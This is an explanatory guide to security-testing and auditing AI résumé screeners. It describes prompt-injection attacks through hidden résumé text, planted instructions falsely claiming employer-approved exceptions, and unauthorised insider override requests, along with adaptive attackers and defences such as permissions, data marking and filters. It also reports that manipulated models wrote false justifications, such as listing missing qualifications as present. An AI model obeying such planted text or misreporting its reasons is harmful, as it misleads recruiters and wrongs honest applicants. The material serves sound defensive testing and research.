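Attacks used in testing also have to be adapted to the defence. Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed lists of attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. When Nasr and colleagues let an attacking model revise its text after each failure, the success rate against 12 popular defences rose from nearly 0% to over 90%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a three-stage test whose last stage gives the attacker ten rounds to work around the specific defence. One defence, which cleans the input, failed noticeably often only in that stage.

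A short test can miss serious weaknesses even when the attacker adapts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had a program try to extract three secrets from a chatbot's instructions, with ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, five common defences had leaked something, but none had reached the researchers' threshold for a critical leak. All five eventually reached it, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. Against each defence, the attacker made little progress for many rounds and then succeeded abruptly.

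### Why no successes can still mean a 3% rate

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with no successes is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A system that attackers can manipulate 3% of the time would therefore pass such a test about once in every 20 tries. When every attack fails, the upper limit on the attack success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so it takes about 300 failed attacks in a row to support a rate below 1%.

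The attempts must be independent, so 100 rewordings of the same idea don't count as 100 attempts. The limit also applies only to attackers like the one in the test. The weaker attackers in Google's study broke none of the 100 scenarios, which on its own would suggest a rate below 3%, but the strongest broke 13 with the same number of attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to attacks that a detector misses. Zhang and colleagues manually checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both of their detectors had passed, and found no hidden text. That result is compatible with 3% of the passed résumés containing hidden text. This would be about 1,800 résumés, more than twice the 793 that the cheaper detector flagged. The researchers rightly describe their prevalence estimate as a lower bound.

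### Measuring what a defence blocks by mistake

A screener that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the tester also has to measure how often the system still carries out legitimate requests and treats honest applicants correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but only 0.9% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged roughly 9,700 résumés. PromptArmor and PromptGuard raised far fewer false alarms but caught only seven and five, respectively. They look mainly for commands, so they have trouble distinguishing a hidden list of skills from an ordinary one.

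Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing each new defence for security and other qualities together. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes four measures for defences that operate outside the model: how often attacks succeed, how much of the undefended system's usefulness remains, how often the system asks someone for approval, and how much extra processing the defence needs. For a résumé screener, the tester should also compare honest applicants' scores with and without the defence, separately for each protected group.

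### A test of permissions and planted instructions

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested how well résumé screeners judge candidates and resist interference. They took 14 job descriptions from India, in fields ranging from software to medicine, and had a language model write a résumé for each that met only the essential requirements. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave 15 versions per job, or 210 résumés. Fifteen experts in these fields compared pairs of versions, and about 80% of their judgements matched the intended order.

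Four models with downloadable weights assessed the résumés: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They used six formats: a shortlist-or-reject decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four.

Scores reflected missing qualifications much better than yes-or-no decisions did. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, every model's average score fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. DeepSeek shortlisted the weaker résumé less often for 12 of the jobs, but Nemotron did so for only two. MiniMax shortlisted every version of one software engineer's résumé, although the résumé's average score dropped from 72.0 to 59.5 when the three qualifications were missing. When choosing between two candidates, all four models favoured whichever came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek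 picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first.

These results also affect security testing. If a model already shortlists unqualified candidates, planted text has no decision to change, so the attack success rate can be low even if the model is vulnerable. The cut-off score that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer that changes models can't assume that a cut-off of 70 still means the same thing.

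Changing the name on the résumé made little or no difference on average. Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes and tribes had no significant effect. In a parallel test with names associated with US racial and ethnic groups, 29 comparisons were significant, all for Nemotron. Nemotron's median score for the same surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

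### Unauthorised insiders and instructions in résumés

Roy and colleagues simulated a dishonest insider by having a user without the necessary authority ask the screener to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist the candidate. The models complied about 65% of the time when their instructions contained only the hiring rule. Adding a rule that nobody could override decisions, or that only certain users could, reduced this to about 6%. Compliance fell to about 1% when the system also replaced the spaces in the user's text with a special character, so that the model could distinguish it from the employer's instructions.

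The application supplied the user's identity separately, so a recruiter who typed that they were an administrator rarely succeeded. With permissions and marking combined, three of the four models followed every authorised request, and GPT-OSS followed no unauthorised ones. A complete ban on overrides stopped unauthorised requests about as well as permissions did, but it would also have blocked legitimate exceptions.

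Roy and colleagues also planted instructions at the top, middle or end of résumés. Some ordered a favourable decision, some falsely claimed that the employer had approved an exception, and others tried to lower the standard of evidence. They report that separating the résumé text from the model's own instructions reduced compliance with the planted ones from about 96% to below 6%.

The results differed greatly between models. Warning GPT-OSS that the résumé was data and not a source of instructions was alone enough to stop every attack in the test. MiniMax and DeepSeek became much more resistant when the system also marked the résumé text. Nemotron still followed planted instructions despite both measures, so an employer that uses it should not rely on the overall figure.

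When an attack succeeded, the model's stated reasons were often wrong. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which the model's original decision was not the one the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, with rates ranging from 8 of 617 for GPT-OSS to 42 of 533 for MiniMax. All 93 reversed decisions had a new problem in the justification, such as listing a missing qualification as present, compared with only 8 of the 2,098 unchanged decisions.

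Roy and colleagues emphasise that a model can resist an attack and still justify its answer inaccurately, but this happened in just 0.4% of cases. The 93 reversals seem more important in practice. A recruiter who reads only the model's reasons may find a convincing case for an unqualified candidate, but would have a good chance of noticing the problem by checking those reasons against the résumé.

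The study used synthetic résumés and did not test how a parser extracts text from real files. More importantly, the attackers did not adapt to the defences, so the rates of 1% and 6% could be much higher against an attacker who does.

### Repairs that work even if the model obeys the attacker

OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. The strongest repair is to enforce permissions outside the model. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, the permission rules were still text that the model had to follow. In a safer design, the application checks the recruiter's login before it records an exception and rejects unauthorized changes, whatever the model writes. The model also has no access to other applicants' files or to tools it doesn't need.

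The tester can confirm this repair by replacing the model with a script that requests every forbidden action, and checking that the application rejects them all and still performs the permitted ones. The rules can still contain mistakes or depend on labels that an attacker can influence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* therefore recommends testing with attackers who know the rules, and leaves open whether such defences withstand them.

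Permissions cannot protect an output that the model is supposed to produce. The screener must be able to give scores, so no access rule prevents hidden text from raising a score from 66 to 90.

### Separating data from instructions

The next strongest repair is to keep untrusted text apart from instructions, with a warning and clear markers around the résumé. In another design, a model with no tools copies qualifications into fixed fields, and a second model scores those fields. Barach reports that separation stopped every attack in a test on 104 synthetic documents, while 16.7% of attacks still worked with filtering but no separation. But the screener in that test was a simulation designed to ignore instructions inside the markers, which largely guaranteed the result. Nemotron's behaviour shows that real models may still follow those instructions.

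Separating instructions from data also doesn't stop hidden keywords, because they are false or invisible data, not instructions. A parser can remove them by passing on only the text a human can see on the page. An applicant can still lie in visible text, but a recruiter can read and question it.

To confirm the separation, the tester has to repeat the injection tests with the exact model in use and let the attacker adapt. The retest should also include honest résumés, because marking or encoding could make a résumé harder for the model to read. Roy and colleagues did not measure whether their defences affected the model's judgement of qualifications.

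### Checking outputs before other software uses them

Ordinary code can reject a score that isn't a number from 0 to 100, convert special characters so that a browser displays them as text, and block a response that contains a password. The equivalent for generated code is to keep it out of use until it passes static analysis and tests with hostile inputs.

In Deep and colleagues' study, the program that scored leaks found none in 15,000 attempts when a filter blocked responses containing passages from the secret instructions. Like the filter, that program searched for exact matches, so both could have missed a password the model had encoded, which weakens the result. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. Their advice to keep secrets out of the model's instructions where possible is still sound, because a model can't reveal a password it never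 receives.

The tester can confirm that an output check works by sending it bad outputs directly, including altered versions of the canaries. Such a check will not detect a correctly formatted score that the applicant does not deserve.

### Filters and human approval

Input filters are easy to add, but attackers can often reword their text to get past them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that filters built on language models are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. In Barach's test, the filter detected 94.4% of the attacks, and all the attacks it missed were in text visible to humans. This limits the attacker somewhat, because a recruiter is likely to open a résumé that gets a high score.

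Filters designed for documents work better than general ones. Zhang and colleagues' second detector compares the extracted text with an image of the page. When it flags a résumé, it is right 93% of the time, compared with 86% for the cheaper detector. But it costs $0.0134 per résumé instead of about $0.0001, and it missed some manipulated résumés that the cheaper one caught. Employers using either detector should have a person review flagged résumés instead of rejecting them automatically. Testers should try the filter on reworded attacks and on honest résumés with unusual templates.

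Human approval is the final safeguard, and it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo. A careful reviewer can catch an undeserved score that passes every automated check. But reviewers tend to follow the system's recommendation, and frequent requests for approval encourage them to approve without reading. They need to see the original résumé and the job requirements, not just the model's reasons. The employer can measure reviewers' performance by adding manipulated test cases to the queue, then counting how many they catch and how many honest applicants they wrongly stop.

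### Confirming that a repair worked

After a repair, the tester should first repeat the attack that exposed the weakness. If 20 of 100 planted instructions worked before the repair and none of the same 100 works afterwards, the repair may be effective only against those 100. The tester therefore also needs new attacks from an attacker who knows about the repair and has at least as many attempts as before.

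The retest should also include legitimate requests and the comparison of honest applicants by group, because a repair can change scores unrelated to the attack. An employer can automate much of the retest and run it before any new model, parser, set of instructions or permission rule goes live.

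## Rating the risks and deciding whether to deploy

An employer needs more than an impact ratio or an attack success rate to decide whether to launch a system. Someone has to work out how many people a problem would affect and how badly, what already limits the damage, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A risk assessment is the written record of that reasoning. It should be specific enough that a reader who disagrees with the decision can find the step they dispute.

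### One record for each finding

The figures in this example are invented. A job draws 2,400 applicants, and 600 of them belong to a group with an impact ratio of 0.76. The screener passes 50% of the other applicants. Based on security tests, an estimated 1% of résumés carry hidden instructions, and 4% of those instructions work.

| Entry | Unequal selection | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Impact ratio of 0.76, z of about 5 | 4% of planted instructions succeed |
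| People affected | About 72 fewer selected than at parity | About one wrongly advanced, who may displace someone |
| Severity | Lost chance at this job, and at others if employers share the model | Lost chance for the displaced applicant |
| Likelihood | Recurs with similar applicants and the same system | Depends on how many applicants try and how good their text is |
| Existing safeguards | Recruiters read the shortlist, which does not help rejected applicants | Recruiters read the shortlist and may notice a weak candidate |
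| Remaining risk | About 72 applicants per job of this size | About one now, possibly over 100 later |
| Owner | Head of recruitment | Head of security |
| Decision | No launch with automatic rejection | Strip invisible text before launch, retest monthly |

The group's selection rate is 0.76 × 50%, or 38%, so 228 of its 600 members pass. At 50%, 300 would pass, a shortfall of 72. Given sampling error, a shortfall anywhere from about 45 to 99 is plausible. The figure of 72 assumes that everyone else still passes at 50%. If the employer can take only the 1,128 people who pass now, an equal rate for everyone would be 47%, and the shortfall would be 54. Assessors should state which comparison they use. They can't identify the people affected, because nobody knows which of the group's 372 rejected applicants would have passed.

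### Why the security figure can jump

The second estimate, for the security weakness, is 2,400 × 1% × 4%, or about one applicant. On these figures, the unequal selection is clearly the more urgent problem, but applicants can change both rates in the security estimate.

If a popular video persuades 10% of applicants to hide instructions, about ten will succeed. If someone instead finds wording that works 60% of the time, about 14 will. If both happen, 144 will succeed, which is twice the shortfall from unequal selection. Both could easily happen together, because people share wording that works. The impact ratio can also change, for instance with a new model or different applicants, but normally nobody is trying to make it worse.

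The security entry therefore needs a range and a trigger for reopening it, such as a doubling in the share of résumés that the filter flags. It also needs a separate rating for each possible result of an attack. If a planted instruction could make the screener disclose other applicants' files, one successful attack might affect all 2,400 people.

A common shortcut is to rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply them. This gives a frequent minor harm (5 × 2) the same score as a rare catastrophic one (2 × 5), although they call for different responses. Without the data behind the ratings, a reader can't tell whether a 2 for likelihood came from 300 failed attacks or from a guess.

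### Averages that hide severe harm

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, define risk as the severity of possible consequences together with the uncertainty about them. A risk rating needs both, but published research often leaves out the uncertainty. Of the 21 fairness metrics for hiring that they examined, 20 measured only severity. Of 28 sets of published results, 21 gave no indication of how much the results varied.

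They then re-analysed an earlier experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified Black and White men for real job descriptions. The average impact ratio in the top 50 was 0.76, but the ratio for individual rankings ranged from 0.04 to 1. A ratio of 0.04 means the top 50 had 48 men from one group and two from the other.

Wilson and colleagues summarise such results in a one-page AI Risk Report Card. It lists the activity, the consequence, its severity, the random variation, the gaps in knowledge and an overall rating, which for this model was "very high risk". Separating random variation from gaps in knowledge is useful because only more research can reduce those gaps. But the example card describes the variability as "minimal" because the average is precise to within 0.01. A manager could easily take this to mean that the model treats groups similarly in every job. The researchers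 have not yet tested whether the card helps its readers. An assessor who uses the format should add the worst-affected jobs and the number of applicants to each.

### What three frameworks make the assessor do

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023, and NIST is revising it. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, a summary, lists the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including harmful bias and information security. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. An organisation that relies on the framework should check how the revised version covers bias before adopting it.

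ISO/IEC 42005, a standard first published in May 2025, gives guidance on AI impact assessment (ISO, 2025). The law firm CMS says in its overview, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, that the assessor should evaluate the magnitude and likelihood of each impact. The organisation sets its own thresholds.

Canadian federal departments must use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and anyone else may reuse it. The tool's current page is dated 28 May 2026.

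| Framework | What the assessor does | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Assigns responsibility, describes the context, measures the risks, then ranks and treats them | The organisation's judgement |
| ISO | Defines scope, timing, responsibilities and thresholds, then documents uses, foreseeable misuse, affected people, harms and benefits | The organisation's thresholds and approval process |
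| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and publishes the result | A fixed formula that gives one of four impact levels |

The Canadian formula is the easiest to check, but a single mitigation point can change a system's impact level. Risk answers add up to at most 169 points and mitigation answers to at most 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62, may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system scores 95 for risk, or 56% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points it stays at 56%, which is Level III (high impact), but with 62 it drops to 48%, which is Level II (moderate impact). This change can affect the type of peer review and the amount of human involvement the department needs.

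The other weakness is that assessors who don't know an answer must select the option with the lowest score, so an unknown risk is scored as if it were low. An organisation that borrows the questionnaire should give unknown risks the highest score until someone finds the answer. It also shouldn't compare scores across versions, because an earlier version had fewer questions (51 on risk and 34 on mitigation).

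A sensible approach for the résumé screener would combine ISO's process for planning and approval, Canada's questions as a checklist, and the measured numbers of people affected instead of a total score.

### Setting the limits before the tests

An employer that has paid for a screener and then measures a ratio of 0.76 has an obvious reason to set the lowest acceptable ratio at 0.75. The choice of this limit can matter as much as the data. In the re-analysis by Wilson and colleagues, 55% of rankings fell below a limit of 0.8, but only 21% fell below 0.67.

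Neither percentage means much without a comparison with chance. If 50 people were picked at random from a large pool split equally between two groups, the lower selection rate would be less than 0.8 times the higher one about 48% of the time. A limit for small shortlists should therefore also require the difference in rates to be statistically significant.

Under ISO's standard, an organization sets its thresholds before the assessment. The employer could decide in advance not to launch the screener if any job has a statistically significant ratio below 0.8, or if the system discloses even one planted item from another applicant's file. For attacks, the limit should apply to the highest success rate compatible with the test results, not to the observed rate. The employer also needs a rule for inconclusive results, such as more testing or no launch, so that a test too small to find anything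 doesn't count as a pass.

Thresholds for individual alerts have to be based on data from the workplace where they will be used. Barach found that a threshold for flagging biased decisions transferred poorly from one dataset to another. Reviewers get more cases than they can handle if the threshold is too strict, and miss harm if it is too loose. The employer can set it on one labelled sample and test it on another.

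### When a human reviewer is a real safeguard

Experiments give little support for automatically lowering the rating of the remaining risk because a human reviews the output. Many assessments list this review as a safeguard and lower the rating accordingly.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people who chose evenly between racial groups on their own followed a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time. The 528 participants completed 1,526 résumé-screening tasks. In each, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two White men and two men from another racial group had similarly good résumés, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

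The 90% figure comes from high-status jobs for which the AI recommended only one group, and it was about the same whichever group the AI recommended. When the AI was less biased, participants' choices closely matched the rates at which it recommended each group. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them. For high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

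The participants were recruited online, and the AI was simulated. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one. Reviewers may resist more when a recommendation is plainly wrong, but recommendations seldom are when the candidates are similar and near a cut-off.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests above fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

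The best counter-evidence is in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, which covers 58,765 jobs on a Danish recruitment platform. If the platform had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates, it would have contacted women at 0.70 times the rate of men. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the AI's list and 0.85 when they looked at the list and then searched for themselves. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so differences between jobs may explain part of the gap.

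The improvement probably depended on how these recruiters worked. The platform hid names and photographs, and recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job on average. The ratio was only 0.79 among candidates they took from the AI's list, compared with 0.88 among those they found afterwards. Much of the improvement therefore came from people the recruiters added themselves, and a reviewer who only approves or rejects the AI's suggestions cannot add anyone.

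In the illustrative example, a recruiter who sees only the shortlist can't help any of the 72 people. Someone also has to review the 1,272 rejections, which would take 106 hours at five minutes each. An employer that allocates ten hours has not provided this safeguard, even if its policy includes it. It could instead review rejections close to the cut-off and a random sample of the rest, and count only the benefit of that smaller review.

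Reviewers should see the résumé and record a view before they see the score. They need the authority to overrule the score and written guidance on when to do so. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend letting reviewers explain their overrides and giving them data on their own decisions and biases. These measures could plausibly work, but the employer still has to test them by calculating the impact ratio after review. If reviewers recover 30 of the 72 lost selections, the remaining risk is 42 lost selections.

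The employer should repeat this measurement, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later gradually returned to their earlier habits.

### Who signs, and when to restrict the launch

The person who signs should have the power to stop the launch and should answer for the resulting decisions. At an employer, this might be the head of recruitment or an executive above them. Testers should sign only to confirm that the results are accurate, and the vendor should not approve the remaining risk, because it doesn't make the hiring decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* normally requires the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme to complete and publish the assessment. If the executive launches despite the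 security team's objection, the record should include the objection and the executive's reasons.

A restricted launch makes sense if the restriction prevents the harm that the tests found and the organisation can tell when the restriction stops working. Telling recruiters to "use the score with caution" meets neither condition. The employer could use the screener only for jobs where its test results stayed within the limits, or run it in the background without showing anyone the scores. The employer could also remove the model's access to email and other applicants' files. Each restriction needs an owner and an end date, after which the system stops unless someone approves it again on new evidence.

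None of this helps if the employer writes the assessment after signing the contract and announcing the launch date, because the author then has little reason to record a risk that would justify stopping. Canadian departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of design, when it can still change the system, and again before it goes live, to check what they actually built. ISO advises reassessing before a significant change. An outsider can often spot a late assessment from the dates. The limits should predate the test results, and the test results should predate the approval.

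## Agreeing what an independent audit covers and who may do it

An employer that has tested its own screener and approved the launch may want an outsider to check the work, and some laws and customers require it. What an outside auditor can find depends largely on the contract the two sides sign first. For example, an auditor hired to examine how a vendor builds its models won't discover what happened to last year's applicants.

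### What to put in writing

The table lists what the contract and the final report should both state, using the résumé screener as the example.

| Item | For the résumé screener | What a reader should ask |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Model, instructions, parser, filters, cut-off of 70 and the recruiter's role | Is this the version now in use? |
| Use and period | Warehouse and finance jobs, January to June | Do these jobs and applicants resemble mine? |
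| Criteria | No job with a statistically significant impact ratio below 0.8 | Would two auditors reach the same answer? |
| Groups | Sex, race, age, disability and combinations of them | Who is missing, and why? |
| Bias tests | Selection rates for each job from real decisions, plus matched inputs | Who ran the tests, and on whose data? |
| Security tests | Hidden text, data leaks and unauthorised requests | How many attempts did the attacker get, and did the attacker adapt? |
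| Governance and complaints | Approvals, overrides, and applicants' complaints with their outcomes | Did the auditor read the complaints or only the complaints policy? |
| Exclusions | Everything left out, with reasons | Could the likeliest harm be in an excluded part? |
| Assurance level | What the auditor verified and what the auditor took on trust | Would the conclusion survive if the company had lied? |
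| Right to publish | The auditor may publish bad findings after a fixed period for repairs | Could the company have buried this report? |

Complaints deserve more attention than they usually get. Few employers know which applicants have a disability, so repeated complaints from people who use screen readers may be the only sign of a problem.

A fixed scope can also protect the company from scrutiny if the auditor notices a serious problem just outside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends agreeing the criteria in advance but letting auditors choose their own methods and adjust the scope as they learn more. A contract can allow this by treating the agreed list as a minimum that the auditor may extend but the client may not shorten.

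### How an auditor reaches an opinion

In a criteria-based audit, the auditor collects evidence on each criterion, decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and combines these judgements into an overall opinion. *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024), by the auditing firm BABL AI, is a published example. HackerRank runs skills tests for employers. Its software takes webcam pictures of candidates during a test and flags possible cheating, for instance when it finds no face in 90% of the pictures or two faces in one of them.

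BABL AI required HackerRank to show that it had tested for disparate impact by race and gender, that someone was accountable for the risk of bias, and that it had assessed that risk within the past year. The auditors inspected documents and samples of the test data, interviewed employees and watched some of the analysis. HackerRank passed the audit because it met all three requirements.

Passing BABL AI's audit means only that a company met the criteria. One criterion requires the company to justify a group's disadvantage if that group's impact ratio is below 0.8, so a system with a large disparity could in principle pass. BABL AI states that it did not certify the software as free of bias.

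Published passes are also poor evidence of how common bad systems are, because companies that would clearly fail may never reach the audit. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* explains that the firm first asks prospective clients whether they have done enough testing to qualify, and gives guidance to those that haven't.

### Checking the company's tests or running new ones

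HackerRank ran the bias tests itself, and BABL AI checked them. HackerRank had too little data on its own candidates' race and gender, so it used FairFace, a public collection of 108,501 labelled photographs of faces. A photograph counted as "selected" if the software did not flag it. Every group had a selection rate of 1.000, so every impact ratio was 1.000 too.

This result shows that the software can find a face in a photograph from a collection of faces. It is weak evidence that the software can find the face of a dark-skinned candidate with a cheap webcam in a badly lit room. The published rates also cover only the check for a missing face, not the possibility that the software mistakes one candidate for two people. HackerRank reports using 100 images per category, but the results list at least 2,000 for each combination of race and gender, and the summary does not explain the difference.

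BABL AI warned readers that the data were limited in amount and quality, but it left its opinion unchanged. That was consistent with its criteria, under which HackerRank had to justify its choice of data. A stricter auditor could have required a harder test, because perfect scores for every group may only mean that the test was too easy.

BABL AI says it checks a company's tests instead of running its own because this costs less, takes less time, needs no connection to the company's systems and reduces the auditor's liability. The firm admits that "companies can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors noticing.

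Recalculating selection rates from the original records is mostly division, so skipping it to save money is hard to justify. Running new security tests or matched-input tests costs more. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to recalculate all the selection rates, repeat a sample of the company's other tests, and add at least one test that the company has not seen.

### How much confidence the conclusion claims

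Auditors in other fields offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. BABL AI claimed reasonable assurance, which it defines as high confidence but no guarantee of catching every important misstatement. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for developers of the most capable models.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests one system and relies heavily on the company's information |
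| 2, moderate | Months | Repeats a sample of the company's tests and interviews staff about wider practices |
| 3, high | Years | Has full access to the models and may examine any area of concern |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Looks for deliberate deception |

The first two levels can detect mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud, and the other two are infeasible for now, according to the paper. Few employers need the higher levels for a résumé screener. But an auditor who claims "reasonable assurance" should still state in the report which facts they verified.

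Stating a level of assurance is one of the paper's eight principles. Two others concern coverage. Audits should address misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms, and they should examine the whole company, because an audit of only the flagship product can miss a riskier internal one. The remaining principles are deep but secure access, continuous monitoring, independent experts, rigorous methods and clear reporting.

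Continuous monitoring is the easiest principle to apply to hiring. Auditors should list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change. For the résumé screener, a new model or a different cut-off would suspend the audit's conclusion until someone had reviewed the change.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

The company being audited usually pays the auditor. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists alternatives, such as payment by insurers, from a fund run by a regulator, or through a levy on the industry. Insurers are a promising option because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works, and the paper doesn't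 recommend one.

The researchers who audited pymetrics, the hiring company discussed earlier, tried to keep the client's payment from influencing the audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that pymetrics paid a grant to their employer, Northeastern University, and that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings. Pymetrics therefore couldn't withhold payment over a bad result. The researchers also published the contract and the budget. These measures would not stop auditors from hoping for future work from the client.

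A company that can choose its auditor can influence the audit even if an industry levy pays for it, because it can approach several firms and hire the one with the mildest criteria. Standard contract terms would make this harder, and having a regulator or insurer appoint the auditor would prevent it.

An auditor that advised on the system's design would be judging its own advice, and one that also sells the client consulting could lose a contract larger than the audit if its report is critical. Rules in other fields often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a threat to independence. A small audit firm with eight equal clients gets 12.5% from each, so new firms could struggle to meet the 10% limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a higher limit may be necessary where there are few possible clients.

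A cooling-off period is a required gap before someone moves between a company and its auditor. Without one, auditors may go easy on former colleagues or a future employer. Because experts are scarce, the paper proposes letting people who recently worked for the company do narrow technical tasks in the audit but not lead it. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company, and the paper suggests they may also need to sign their findings personally.

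The client should be able to correct factual errors, with its objections and the auditor's answers on record. It should not control publication, because it could then keep a bad result secret. The pymetrics contract gave the company 30 days to fix problems privately before the researchers could publish them, and the researchers had the final say over the text.

A respected organisation can be named on an audit report without having controlled the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 international exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed tasks and translated test data. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and no record shows that Kenya ran the models. The paper counts an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement, publish their findings, and run and repeat the tests. Readers of a hiring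 audit that names a university should check whether the university ran the tests or only supplied some of the cases.

### Auditors that use the same AI

An auditor's financial independence does not help if its tools make the same mistakes as the system it audits. Suppose an audit firm uses a language model to find résumés that an automated screener scored unfairly. If the screener relies on the same model, the audit may miss those unfair scores.

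*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A separate firm that the client pays gets a 2 for control. If it uses the same model and software as the client, it gets a 0 for technology, and so 0 overall.

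Their argument about shared technology rests on a simple formula. If the system and the auditor each miss a share $p$ of faults, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{share that both miss} = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each misses 10% of faults ($p$ = 10%), both miss 1% of faults when their mistakes are unrelated and 10% when their mistakes are identical. Buying from different vendors only partly solves the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' mistakes, at which two judges would both miss about 5% of faults.

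In their model, an outside firm that uses the client's model family finds and reports 8.9% of the hardest type of faults that the system missed, while an internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records finds and reports 51.6%. But they chose the model's inputs instead of measuring them, so the figures only illustrate the argument. They focus mainly on AI that acts with little supervision, and they think a conventional audit is enough for a classifier that scores applications for a human to decide on. Whenever an auditor uses AI, though, it is still worth checking whether that AI shares technology with the client's system.

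### Standards for auditors

AI auditing is not yet an established profession. One of the few formal standards is ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and processes for managing AI. It requires these organisations to be impartial, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not cover shared technology or the integrity of evidence. A certificate also concerns how the company manages AI, so it doesn't establish that any particular screener treats applicants fairly.

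The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but found the quality of their services unclear. Certificates of competence existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The government compared three remedies: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying methods such as a bias audit, and accrediting firms.

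It chose to start with individuals. Experts still disagree about the best methods, so a quality mark for a method could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and there were few standards to accredit firms against. However, UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems.

A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work on the new profession in 2026. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, it will produce a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map what information auditors need. It has yet to decide whether auditors should earn a certificate or join a register. Until it does, buyers have to judge auditors themselves, for instance by reading their earlier reports and asking who will do the work.

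### The charge of audit-washing

Critics argue that paid audits often produce reassurance instead of scrutiny. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms. It cites the outside privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires after some settlements. These assessments are easier to pass because they measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services during the same period. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring systems and concluded that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

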